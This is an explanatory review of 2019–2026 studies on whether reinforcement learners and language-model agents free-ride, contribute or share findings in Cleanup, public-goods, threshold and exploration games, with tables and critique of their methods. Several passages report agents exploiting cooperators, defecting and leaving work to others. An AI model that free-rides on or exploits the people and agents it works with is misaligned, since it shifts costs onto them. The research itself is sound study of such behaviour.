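Agents can sometimes learn to cooperate without any change to their rewards if they can choose their partners. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi trained selfish learners on the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. When partners were assigned at random, the agents learned to defect every time. When they could choose partners after seeing each candidate's last move, they first learned to pick cooperators and exploit them. Later they learned to retaliate, and after about 15,000 rounds of training,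 most cooperated. This works only if agents can avoid defectors, and a cleaner in Cleanup can't because the apples grow for everyone.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Guo, Shi and colleagues measured how much agents need to care about one another's rewards. Each agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so that with n agents its total is

$$s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i} r_j .$$

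If each of five agents keeps a third of its reward and splits the rest equally among the other four, each of those four gets a sixth. An agent therefore gains half as much from an apple another agent collects as from one it collects itself.

| Value of another agent's apple, relative to one's own | Mean return in Cleanup (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| 0 (separate rewards) | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1,260 ± 87 |
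| 0.5 | 1,780 ± 340 |
| 0.75 | 1,310 ± 410 |
| 1 (team reward) | 970 ± 90 |

The rise from 0 to 1,260 shows that the agents could clean and that changing their incentives was enough to make them do it. A full team reward does worse than partial sharing, which Guo, Shi and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of credit assignment. Letting agents keep some of their own reward therefore seems to help them learn, but results vary so much between runs that the exact best level of sharing is uncertain.

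*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) applied the same kind of sharing to agents that had already learned to be selfish. When they kept 25% of their own rewards, they cooperated again and one became a full-time cleaner, but they did not return to cooperation when they kept 29%. To get this result, each owner would have to give up most of its agent's earnings and rely on the other owners to do the same.

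Agents trained on their collective reward can still divide the gains unequally. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) found that when four agents were trained this way, one mostly cleaned while another monopolised the apples. The paper's training method, which balances individual and group rewards, raised the return of the worst-off agent. Jaques and colleagues had earlier found that whenever five agents trained on collective reward earned a total above 20, at least one of them earned nothing.

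Progress on group size has been modest. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) studied ten agents in Cleanup, but language models wrote the agents' policies as code and optimised them jointly. The paper notes that the resulting cooperation isn't an equilibrium among self-interested agents. The clearest improvement is in speed. SocialJax runs Cleanup 50 to 140 times faster than the older software, which makes larger experiments much more practical.

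### Cleaning is not information gathering

Two features of Cleanup probably make free-riding worse than it would be with a shared report. When one agent eats an apple, nobody else can have it, so a cleaner loses food to its rivals while it is away from the orchard. A finding in a shared report isn't used up when others read it. Waste also keeps coming back, whereas some facts need to be found only once.

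The remedies, on the other hand, may work better in Cleanup than they would in research. A contract in Cleanup can be based on how many pieces of waste an agent clears, since the pieces are much alike. Searches are just as easy to count, but a search may find nothing new, and an agent may not share what it finds.

Some experiments come closer to information gathering. In one game that Jaques and colleagues describe, a cleaner at the river couldn't see whether apples had grown. Another agent could see the orchard, and when it turned away, the cleaner could infer that there were no apples. But that agent was earning a bonus for influencing others, and it could already see the orchard, so it gave up nothing to learn whether there were apples.

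*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models instead of reinforcement learners. Five agents had to discover which ordered pairs of tools removed which kinds of waste, and only 7 of the 16 pairs worked. The agents played five trials under the same hidden rules and made nearly all their discoveries in the first two. For seven of the eight models tested, fewer agents then did most of the cleaning. For four models, including GPT-6-Sol, total cleaning and returns also fell, which efficient specialisation would not explain. One agent wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." When five different models played together, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning and earned far less than it did in a team of its own copies, while the models that cleaned least gained the most.

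These agents were free-riding on cleaning rather than discovery. They couldn't talk, and each learned what a pair of tools did only by using it, so no agent could take over another's findings. None of the reinforcement-learning experiments above made an agent with its own reward give anything up to scout, sense or explore for others either. A direct test could hide the location of the apples, let an agent give up harvesting time to look for them, and automatically show the result to the whole group. Comparing the amount of scouting with a solo baseline and with the group optimum would measure the free-riding.

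## Do language models contribute in public-goods games?

The learners in Cleanup began by acting at random and learned to free-ride from their rewards. A language model has done most of its learning before it plays a game, so researchers can describe the public-goods game to it and ask how many tokens it will contribute. Most models contribute something, and some contribute more than people do. But it is often unclear whether a model contributes out of generosity, out of habit or because it misread the payoffs.

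### The human benchmark

In the usual laboratory version, four people each receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds, and every token put in the pool returns 0.4 tokens to each of them, so a selfish player would never contribute. People typically start by contributing about half and then cut back. In the Swiss data that Teo (2026) used as a comparison in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, the average contribution fell by 0.91 tokens a round. A common explanation, given by Long and Teplica (2025) in *The AI in the Mirror*, is that contributors see free-riders earning more and become less willing to give. Fehr and Gächter (2000) found that contributions recover if players can pay to punish one another.

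### Do reasoning models contribute less?

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared them with ordinary models in a 15-round game among seven copies of the same model. At the start of each round, every agent chose between two groups, only one of which let members punish or reward each other after seeing what each had contributed. Each agent then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into its group's pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among that group's members. Agents received another 20 tokens each round, which they could keep or, in the group that allowed it, spend on rewards and punishments. Each token spent either gave another member 1 token or took away 3.

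An agent's incentive to free-ride depended on how many agents had picked the same group. In a group of n members, an agent got back 1.6/n for each token it contributed, which is 0.23 if all seven agents were together and 0.80 in a pair. An agent alone in its group got back 1.60, so it would earn the most by contributing everything. The prompt that asked for a contribution showed earlier rounds but not the current number of members, so an agent apparently had to guess how strong its incentive was.

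| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributions of 5 or less | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
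| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 39.8 |

The four highest contributors were all ordinary models, not reasoning models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models tend to become free-riders, but their table gives some reason to doubt that reasoning is the cause. All the reasoning models come from OpenAI, and they differ from Llama or DeepSeek in much more than reasoning. Users can set o3-mini to reason more or less, and its contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6. The last figure comes from a single run in which the agents swung between cooperating and defecting, so the rise is weak evidence that reasoning increases contributions, but it is still hard to reconcile with the claim that reasoning reduces them.

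o3-mini's payoffs went the other way, falling from 43.7 to 37.0 as effort rose. If nobody punished, agents contributing 12.6 tokens on average would earn about 47.5 a round. The high-effort agents earned less than the 40 they would have had if they had all kept everything. Punishment accounts for the gap, because each one costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3. (A reward only moves a token from one agent to another.)

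In the 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues on which this one is based, people gave 1.66 punishments for every reward. Every model gave more rewards than punishments, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all. By the end of the 2006 experiment, about 93% of players had moved to the group with sanctions. Llama's agents joined that group just as readily and matched the human average contribution of 18.3.

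High contributions in a group with sanctions may be selfish, since rewards can make contributing profitable. They may also result from a mistake. In one round, a Llama agent explained that contributing all 20 tokens would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". In a group of seven this is false unless rewards from the others make up the 0.77 it loses on each token contributed. An o1-mini agent in the group without sanctions wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff", which is correct if the group has other members. Some of the difference between the two models may therefore come from how well they understood the game.

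### Adding reasoning to the same model

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) provides a cleaner test by keeping the model fixed and varying how much it reasons. GPT-4o played a one-off version of the four-player game with a doubled pool and had to contribute either its whole endowment or nothing. In 100 trials without extra reasoning, it contributed 96% of the time. The rate dropped by about 60% when the model had to reason through five or six steps first, and it was 33% with 15 steps. Asking the model to reconsider its first decision lowered the rate by 58%.

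This is much better evidence that reasoning can reduce contributions. One weakness is that GPT-4o wrote its own list of steps, and in one trial the list ended with ensuring self-interest. A step like that gives the model a goal as well as more time to think. Li and Shirado didn't test an equally long list that ended with the group's interest, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the length of the reasoning and how much from its content.

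They also compared three developers' ordinary models with the reasoning models from the same developers.

| Developer | Ordinary model | Contributed | Reasoning model | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | DeepSeek-R1 | 0% |

The difference is in the same direction in each pair, but DeepSeek's ordinary model contributed about as rarely as OpenAI's reasoning model, so reasoning is not the only factor affecting contributions.

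Li and Shirado then mixed GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds. Within a group, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it. But groups with more o1 agents earned less. Four o1 agents together ended with an average of 740 points, compared with 3,932 for four GPT-4o agents. The models also influenced each other. Over the rounds, GPT-4o contributed less and o1 contributed more. In groups with two of each, contributions started at about 58% and ended below 50%.

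Broader surveys of models don't show a general link between reasoning and selfishness. Kumar and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models across six games and found no clear difference in cooperation between models with and without a thinking mode. Asking models to reason step by step also had no effect. These results are averages over different kinds of games, so reasoning could still lower contributions in public-goods games.

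*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, mostly more recent ones, and found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its reasoning ability did. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Among OpenAI's smaller models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. Both families became more capable over that period, which suggests that better reasoning alone does not make a model selfish. Comparisons between large and small models are rough because the leading models played only against scripted opponents, while the smaller ones also played each other. However, hostile opponents don't explain GPT-5 Nano's low rate, since it cooperated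 only 2.1% of the time even after its opponent had just cooperated.

### Contributions that don't fall

Language models can contribute about as much as people in the first round of a public-goods game but far more by the tenth. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested open-weight models in the standard four-player game. Of the eleven models with enough data, eight started within ten percentage points of the human figure of 50%. In the last round, when people contribute about 15%, no model was within ten points of the human figure. Seven models contributed more in the last round than in the first, three contributed the same, and one contributed less.

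Teo found the same thing in a more detailed study of one model family, Qwen 2.5, in sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. He tested 360 combinations of model size, output randomness, numerical precision, game framing, and whether the model had been instruction-trained. On average, contributions rose slightly at every size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round. Contributions did not fall as fast as people's do in any combination.

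When Teo told the largest model what the others had contributed on average, it raised its own contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token in that average, which is close to what people do. It also contributed more when the game had no fixed end. But in all but one test, it contributed its usual amount in a round it knew was the last. Teo concludes that the models choose how much to contribute based on the type of game and then stick to it, without revising their beliefs during play.

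Copies of the same agent can contribute steadily even if they respond to one another. Suppose each of four agents contributes 4 tokens plus 60% of the others' average. If all of them start at 10, they stay at 10 because none of them sees the others change. If one is replaced with an agent that never contributes, the other three drop to 8 in the next round and eventually to about 6.7. GPT-4o's decline alongside o1 looks much more like the case with the free-rider. Human groups nearly always contain some free-riders, so a fairer comparison would put one in the models' groups too.

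Some larger and newer models cooperate less at the end of a game. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro never cooperated in the final round, when their opponent could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds, compared with the usual human rate of 10% to 20%.

Punishment doesn't affect these models the way it affects people, either. When Bin Tareaf let agents pay to punish each other, final contributions fell in four of the nine models he could compare, in one case by 53% of the endowment. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment and didn't change in the two that never punished. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' agents mostly chose rewards when they could, an option Bin Tareaf's agents didn't have.

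### Paying when there is nothing to gain

The clearest evidence that models can contribute out of habit comes from a game with a threshold. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Six players started with 40 units each and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the pool reached 120 units, everyone kept what they had left; otherwise, a catastrophe destroyed all their savings with probability p.

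If nobody contributes, each player can expect to keep 40(1 − p) units, where p is the risk. If everyone contributes an equal share of the target, each keeps 20. The group should therefore contribute nothing when the risk is below 50% and reach the target when it is above. In groups made up of copies of the same model, four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every positive risk, from 10% to certainty. The fifth, Grok 4.20, often contributed far more than the target required. In the original human experiment, groups reached the target in half of the games at a risk of 90% and in none at 10%.

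A very cautious player might contribute 20 units to avoid a 10% chance of losing everything. But at zero risk there is no catastrophe to prevent, so contributing only reduces the player's payoff. The table shows average contributions at zero risk, before and after the researchers switched to neutral wording and told the model that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff".

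| Model | Zero risk, original prompt | Zero risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the original prompt, only GPT-5.6 Luna recognized that there was nothing to protect. Claude Haiku and Gemini also recognized this when the prompt stated the goal, but neutral wording alone made little difference. Even with the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from a low contribution at 10% risk to a full share at 90%. Not knowing the payoffs doesn't seem to explain the remaining behavior. When asked separately, Claude Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified the better strategy at each level of risk, but their play stayed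 the same.

Low contributions in this game are just as easy to misread. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. This looks like last-minute defection, but it doesn't fit an agent that free-rides to save its own resources. When five partners each contributed an equal share, withholding the last 2 units left the pool at 118, 2 short of the target. At 90% risk, that reduced the model's own expected payoff from 20 units to 2.2. The model also skipped the last round equally often whether or not the group needed its contribution.

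Huynh and colleagues describe agents as free-riding when they contribute less alongside generous partners. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna's average contribution fell to 10.5 units in groups with five Grok agents. But if those five contribute as they do among themselves, they put in about 175 units, far more than the target. Any contribution from a sixth player is then wasted, so GPT-5.6 Luna was still contributing more than was best for the group.

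A threshold can also create a real free-rider problem if early contributors get nothing back at first. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* studied a game in which the pool returns nothing until the group has built it up. Groups of Qwen2.5-7B drifted into free-riding and stalled, while groups of Llama3-8B passed the threshold. The paper attributes this to Qwen's stronger reasoning, but comparing two small models from different developers can't establish that. Its more useful result is that agents that promised specific amounts cooperated more, and more steadily, than agents that exchanged vague slogans, probably because others could check those promises against actual contributions.

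### When users choose the instructions

Each of the four battery companies could tell its agent to look after the group or to look after itself, rather than accept the agent's default behavior. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied what happens when users make this choice and copy one another. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for strategies under "Collective" or "Selfish" instructions, and had each model turn its strategies into code. Running code takes so much less compute than querying a model every round that they could simulate groups of up to 256 agents.

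The instructions made a large difference to how often the strategies contributed. Claude's Collective strategies contributed 68% of the time and its Selfish ones 8% when tested against every possible history of a short four-player public-goods game. The rates were 67% and 9% for GPT, and 39% and 14% for Gemini.

In the simulation, 512 users played 20-round games in which the pool doubled each contribution. After each set of games, a user compared its payoff with that of a random peer, and the better the peer had done, the more likely the user was to copy the peer's model and instructions. With groups of four, 40% of users ended up with Collective instructions, and the total payoff was 65% of the way from the worst possible to the best. With groups of 64, those figures were 11% and 4%.

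Part of this collapse follows from the payoffs, because the private return on a token falls from 0.5 in a group of four to 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of Collective agents by chance, and do well enough for others to copy them. The benefit each agent gets from a shared report doesn't shrink with group size, which is why the selfish total in the sampling model didn't fall as the group grew. The result for groups of 64 is therefore probably too pessimistic for information sharing, but a company that switches its agent to selfish instructions still does better than its partners, which gives them a reason to follow.

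### What do the games measure?

Language models are trained on a lot of text about public-goods games, and they may reproduce what people usually do or what textbooks recommend instead of weighing the payoffs. In a transcript in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), a model calls the task "a classic game theory scenario" and writes that a purely self-interested player would contribute nothing. Often the prompt names the game, so the model doesn't have to recognise it. The prompts in *Corrupted by Reasoning* start by announcing a public goods game, and Huynh and colleagues' original prompt also named its game.

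One way to test whether models are calculating or recalling a familiar answer is to change the payoffs so that the familiar answer is wrong. Bin Tareaf did this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or refuses. Normally both get nothing after a refusal, but in the altered version the responder got 40 points for refusing, so it should have rejected any lower offer. Only one of the twelve models, the only reasoning model among them, used the correct cutoff. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including offers of 10. This suggests a less sinister explanation for why reasoning models contribute less, which is that they work out what the rules reward while many ordinary models don't. Another approach is to disguise the game. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) presents the same payoffs as a lab's choice about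 funding shared equipment or a team's choice about its training budget.

The prompts also tend not to state the agent's goal. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave their agents no goal, but they showed each agent its running total, and their example of an agent's history includes its rank, which could easily suggest a contest. A model that contributes nothing may have inferred that its goal is to win. Huynh and colleagues' results show that one sentence about the goal can make a large difference, and smaller details can matter too. In a 20-round game for two players, Long and Teplica told some models that they were playing against a copy of themselves. When both players had selfish instructions, this changed the average contributions of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 by about 3 points out of 10. After the researchers reworded the prompt, stopped repeating the rules and no longer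 asked for reasons, the changes were 0.1 and 0.5 points.

The most serious objection to using these games to study effort is that contributing 20 game tokens takes a model no more work than contributing none. The games therefore can't show whether a model would skip a search to save real tokens. Across Li and Shirado's six games, o1 contributed fewer points than GPT-4o but did far more computation, taking an average of 25.9 seconds to respond compared with GPT-4o's 1.9.

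### Do the games predict teamwork?

Kumar and colleagues tested whether models' behaviour in games carries over to work. After the 41 models had played the six games, the researchers used them in 17,388 simulated science projects. In each project, four small teams shared one pool of credits and worked in sequence to analyse a dataset and write a report. The data were synthetic, so the researchers knew the right answers. A separate language model scored each report from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness. The table shows the average change in each score when a model's behaviour in one game was one standard deviation higher and the other variables in the analysis stayed the same.

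| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing more to the group pool (public goods) | −0.05 | +0.15 | −0.27 |
| More effort where the weakest member sets the result | +0.02 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| Contributing more to avert a shared disaster | +0.002 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| Taking more from a shared resource | −0.07 | +0.65 | No clear effect |
| Taking more when others can impose sanctions | +0.02 | −0.52 | +0.31 |
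| Withdrawing more from a shared production budget | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.23 |

In the public-goods row, models that contributed more wrote less accurate and much less complete reports, although the reports scored higher on quality. This doesn't support Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that cooperative models make better science teams. The last row is the only one in which all three scores point the same way. But withdrawing less isn't always more cooperative in that row's game, because by its formula a group of equal members fails if each withdraws less than 6 of a possible 10.

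The two rows about shared resources are a warning sign because the games are nearly identical, yet one is associated with a large rise in quality and the other with a fall almost as large. This often happens when two measures are so closely correlated that the analysis can't separate their effects. The number of runs also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Each model has one score per game, so there are effectively only 41 cases, and the analysis doesn't account for differences between models that the benchmark scores miss.

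The public-goods game in particular might also fail to predict success here, for two reasons. Its score counts only contributions to an agent's own group, so a model that gives everything to the larger pool, which benefits everyone, scores as low as one that keeps everything. In the science projects, the shared pool of credits gave a selfish agent a reason to overspend rather than hold back.

This study came closest to an experiment by adding a prompt for agents to think about what the others believed and intended. The prompt moved play closer to the group's optimum across the six games. In the science projects, it raised completeness by 0.02 and had no clear effect on accuracy or quality.

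## Do language-model agents search less when they can use each other's findings?

Experiments can test free-riding more directly than a public-goods game does by having agents search for something useful, rewarding each agent for its own results and letting it copy what the others have found. Language models often search less widely in these experiments. It is much less clear that they are leaving the work to one another, because some search too little even when alone.

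### Ten agents and 25 options

The bandit experiment in *From Solo to Social Learning* closely resembles the economists' models of shared exploration. Jha and colleagues had ten agents choose among the same 25 options in each of 100 rounds. Before choosing, an agent could look at one peer's last choice and the reward it gave. An agent that used up its 4,096 tokens before choosing got no reward that round. Solo agents played the same game but could not look at their peers.

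The agents had a reason to free-ride. The options' average payoffs came from a distribution with a mean of 1, and the best of 25 such options yields about 3.8 on average. An agent that already knew an option yielding 3 could therefore expect to lose about 2 points by trying an unfamiliar one, while all ten agents could use whatever it found. Agents had no reason to free-ride to save tokens, since unused tokens expired at the end of each round.

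Agents in this game could earn more by learning from each other. Jha and colleagues tested this with a simple algorithm built on UCB, a rule that gives a bonus to options tried less often. The algorithm applied UCB first to decide whether to learn from a peer, and from which one, and then to pick an option. Its agents earned 25.7 points more over 100 rounds than agents using ordinary UCB alone, mainly because they found good options sooner.

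None of the three language models did clearly better when agents could look at their peers. The table shows the difference between these agents and solo agents running the same model, with standard errors after the ± signs. "Matched cost" compares the reward per round when both groups had used the same number of tokens.

| Model | Reward per round at matched cost | Total reward | Reward per token |
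|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +0.14 ± 0.33 | +1.5% | −29.6% ± 13.4 |
| Ministral-3-14B | +0.37 ± 0.34 | +4.0% | −41.8% ± 11.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.24 ± 0.45 | −20.7% | −51.9% ± 7.8 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, the only statistically significant result in the table is GPT-OSS's drop in reward per token. Qwen and Ministral earned about as much reward as they did alone but used more tokens.

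### Did the agents leave the searching to others?

GPT-OSS groups quickly settled on far fewer options than solo groups did. In a second version of the game, with a practically unlimited number of options, all three models discovered fewer new ones when they could watch their peers.

Some narrowing of the search is sensible. Ten agents working alone need 250 trials in total for each to try all 25 options, whereas a group that shares results needs only 25. Once a group has found the best option, all ten agents should pick it. Copying also seemed to be a good decision for the individual agent. In 93% of the cases that allowed a comparison, the option a GPT-OSS agent copied was better than any it had found itself. So part of the drop in search is efficient, and a planner would choose it too.

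If the agents were saving effort efficiently, though, they should have earned more reward or used fewer tokens, and the GPT-OSS groups did neither. Free-riding doesn't explain this well, because a selfish agent can ignore its peers, so sharing shouldn't leave it worse off than working alone. In the sampling model, selfish agents that shared did better than solo agents, and even in Rogers' paradox the copiers end up no worse off. GPT-OSS's lower reward may be noise. If it is real, its agents were making mistakes, probably by settling on a good option before anyone had found the best one.

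Jha and colleagues tried to fix the agents' two visible problems. To stop agents running out of tokens, they reserved 2,048 of the 4,096 tokens for picking an option. The share of turns completed by Qwen agents that could watch peers then rose by about 20 percentage points. To widen the search, they made the agent pick an option it had neither tried nor seen on a random 15% of turns. GPT-OSS groups then used a wider range of options. But neither change made agents that shared findings reliably better than solo agents under the same rule.

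Forced search raised Ministral's average reward by 1.03 points a round in solo groups but by only 0.33 in sharing groups. If free-riding were the main problem, sharing groups should have gained more, since ten agents can use each discovery. The comparison is imperfect because, under forced search, Ministral's sharing agents left many more turns unfinished than its solo agents did. The rule also required options that were new to the agent, not new to the group, so agents could repeat their peers' trials.

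Even when it worked alone and had no peers to copy, Ministral would have done better by searching more.

### Too little search with nobody to rely on

Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, found the same weakness in a simpler setting. A single agent had 50 arithmetic questions to delegate, one at a time, to either of two peers. One peer answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. Before each choice, the prompt showed how often the agent had asked each peer and how well each had done. Over 30 runs per model, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds, and in many runs they stayed with the worse one. UCB mostly chose the better peer while still checking the other. The models weren't free-riding, because no other agent was going to test the peers for them.

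In this test, choosing the worse peer is easier to excuse than stopping checks after a handful of results. An agent would need to ask each peer about 200 questions before a gap of 10 percentage points reached two standard errors, and an agent that always asked the worse peer lost only five correct answers out of 50 on average.

The problem also appeared in a more realistic task. Ten Qwen agents each held a different passage of text, and only two of the passages contained the evidence for a given question. The agents had to decide whom to ask. Although Choi and colleagues prompted the agents to balance exploring with using what they knew, they still did worse than agents that chose peers at random.

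Copies of one model may also start their search in the same place. He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, had sixteen language-model agents search a space for high payoffs while sharing results over a network. The network's efficiency at spreading information made a significant difference only when the researchers told the agents to randomise their first choices. This may be because, without that instruction, the agents started with such similar choices that they had little new information to share. Agents running Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method for deciding what to try next, got higher payoffs than the language models.

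This makes the results from groups harder to interpret. A model that settles on the first decent option will search even less among peers, because the peers supply decent options sooner, and this looks the same as free-riding. Comparing the model with a solo baseline doesn't separate the two explanations, because both predict less search in a group than alone.

### Sharing written skills

Much of what real agents share can be improved, unlike the options in a bandit. In a second experiment, Jha and colleagues let agents write and revise skill files, which are instructions an agent reads before a task. The task was to write answers that met several automatically checked constraints. Groups of five agents learned for 49 rounds from the same 100 training examples. In each round, an agent could take one learning action: revise a skill, re-test one, leave its skills alone or, in the sharing groups,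 copy the skill a peer had just used. The researchers then measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

| | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds spent copying | 36% | 8% |
| Change in learning tokens per group | −17.3 million ± 2.1 | −1.7 million ± 3.3 |
| Change in final accuracy (percentage points) | −0.58 ± 0.88 | +0.95 ± 1.15 |
| Change in accuracy at matched cost (percentage points) | +0.14 ± 0.35 | +0.98 ± 0.85 |
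| Independent discoveries behind the final skills, sharing | 1 | 2.3 |
| Independent discoveries behind the final skills, solo | 4.8 | 5 |

GPT-OSS groups that shared findings used about a third fewer learning tokens than solo groups and ended with about the same accuracy, although the margin of error allows for a loss of up to about two points. This looks much more like an efficient saving than free-riding. When the solo groups had used as many tokens as the sharing groups used in total, they were 0.14 points behind the sharing groups, and by the end they were 0.58 points ahead. The last third of the solo groups' tokens added about 0.7 points of accuracy, a gain too small to distinguish from noise, and cost about $2.25 per group. Whether a planner would pay that depends on how often the agents will use the skill.

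The agents also had very little to gain by holding back. Using tokens didn't reduce their reward, and solo GPT-OSS agents used only about 13% of their allowance. Copying a peer used up an agent's learning action for the round, which it could otherwise have spent on its own revision, so it had a reason to copy only if it expected the peer's skill to be more useful. Part of the saving came from the experiment's design, because every revision triggered a test on all 100 training examples and copying did not.

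Groups saved even more tokens when software used a simple rule, either random choice or UCB, to decide whether to revise or copy. They used 76–78% fewer learning tokens than agents using a fully automated solo search. Their final accuracy was within about a point of that search's, so most of the independent agents' work was apparently duplication.

The number of independent discoveries, which dropped from 4.8 to one, counts how many different first revisions the five final skills descend from. It doesn't measure effort, because a group that searched hard and always copied its best skill would also end with one. The final skills in sharing groups averaged 3.5 rounds of revision, almost the same as the 3.7 in solo groups. The drop is still the most worrying number in the table because all five agents could inherit the same blind spot. That had no measurable effect on accuracy on this benchmark,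 but it could matter on a task where the first good idea leads to a dead end.

The timing of copying also mattered. Jha and colleagues made every agent copy exactly four times, either within the first ten rounds or spread over the whole run. GLM groups that spread out their copying finished 2.4 points more accurate than those that copied early, and 3.0 points more accurate than solo groups. When agents copied early, 21% of the skills they copied were still the original file that every agent had started with, compared with 4% when copying was spread out. An agent does better to wait until its peers have produced something worth copying, but only if those peers don't wait too.

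### Newer models that pool their data

The models in these experiments were fairly small or are now old, and some of the latest models are much better at using their peers' findings. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) gave each of five copies of a model eight hidden mathematical functions. Each agent could query each function a limited number of times, then had to predict the function's output for new inputs, and was scored only on its own predictions. In some groups, the prompt also included a note that a message board was available, with no mention of other agents and no request to share.

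With eight queries per function and the same functions for everyone, the board raised Gemini 4 Argon's score from 0.63 to 0.94. A perfect score is 1, and always predicting zero scores about 0.5. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gained about 0.1, and the other ten models gained little or nothing.

The results fit diminishing returns. Five agents that pool eight queries each have up to 40 observations of a function, more than the 32 a lone agent could make with the largest budget. When every agent had 32 queries, the benefit to Sol and Astra largely disappeared. In one run, Argon agents asked each other to hold their queries until the first results were in, then divided up the remaining ones. An agent that delays its search for that reason saves the group from duplicating work.

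Claude Fable 5.1 agents usually solved the problem alone and then posted a summary. When they had 16 or 32 queries per function, none of them read any of the others' messages. This is more like the reverse of free-riding, since a free-rider would read the board and post nothing.

Queries and messages were free in this experiment, and agents couldn't transfer queries to other tasks. They would have saved nothing of value by leaving the search to others, so they may not be as willing to share if they are charged for queries or messages.

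### Seeing who contributes

Agents may also be able to see what their peers choose to do. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* tested ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B in several 20-round games. The researchers added up to 90 observation links, each of which let one agent see another's past choices but not its payoffs. They measured the group's total payoff, with each round worth 5% less than the one before. A payoff of 1 in every round is therefore worth

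$$\sum_{t=1}^{20} 0.95^{\,t-1} = \frac{1-0.95^{20}}{0.05} \approx 12.83 .$$

In each round of the discovery game, an agent could take a safe reward of 10 or give up 8 to pull an unknown arm, which was always worth 24. In the public-goods game, each agent had 20 tokens a round, and a contributed token returned 0.5 to its owner and 5 to the group. The lowest and highest totals below follow from these payoffs, and the actual totals then imply how often agents explored and how much they contributed.

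| Game | Nobody explores or contributes | No links | All 90 links | Everybody explores or contributes fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery: group total | 1,283 | 1,823 | 2,031 | 2,053 |
| Discovery: implied share of choices spent exploring | 0% | 70% | 97% | 100% |
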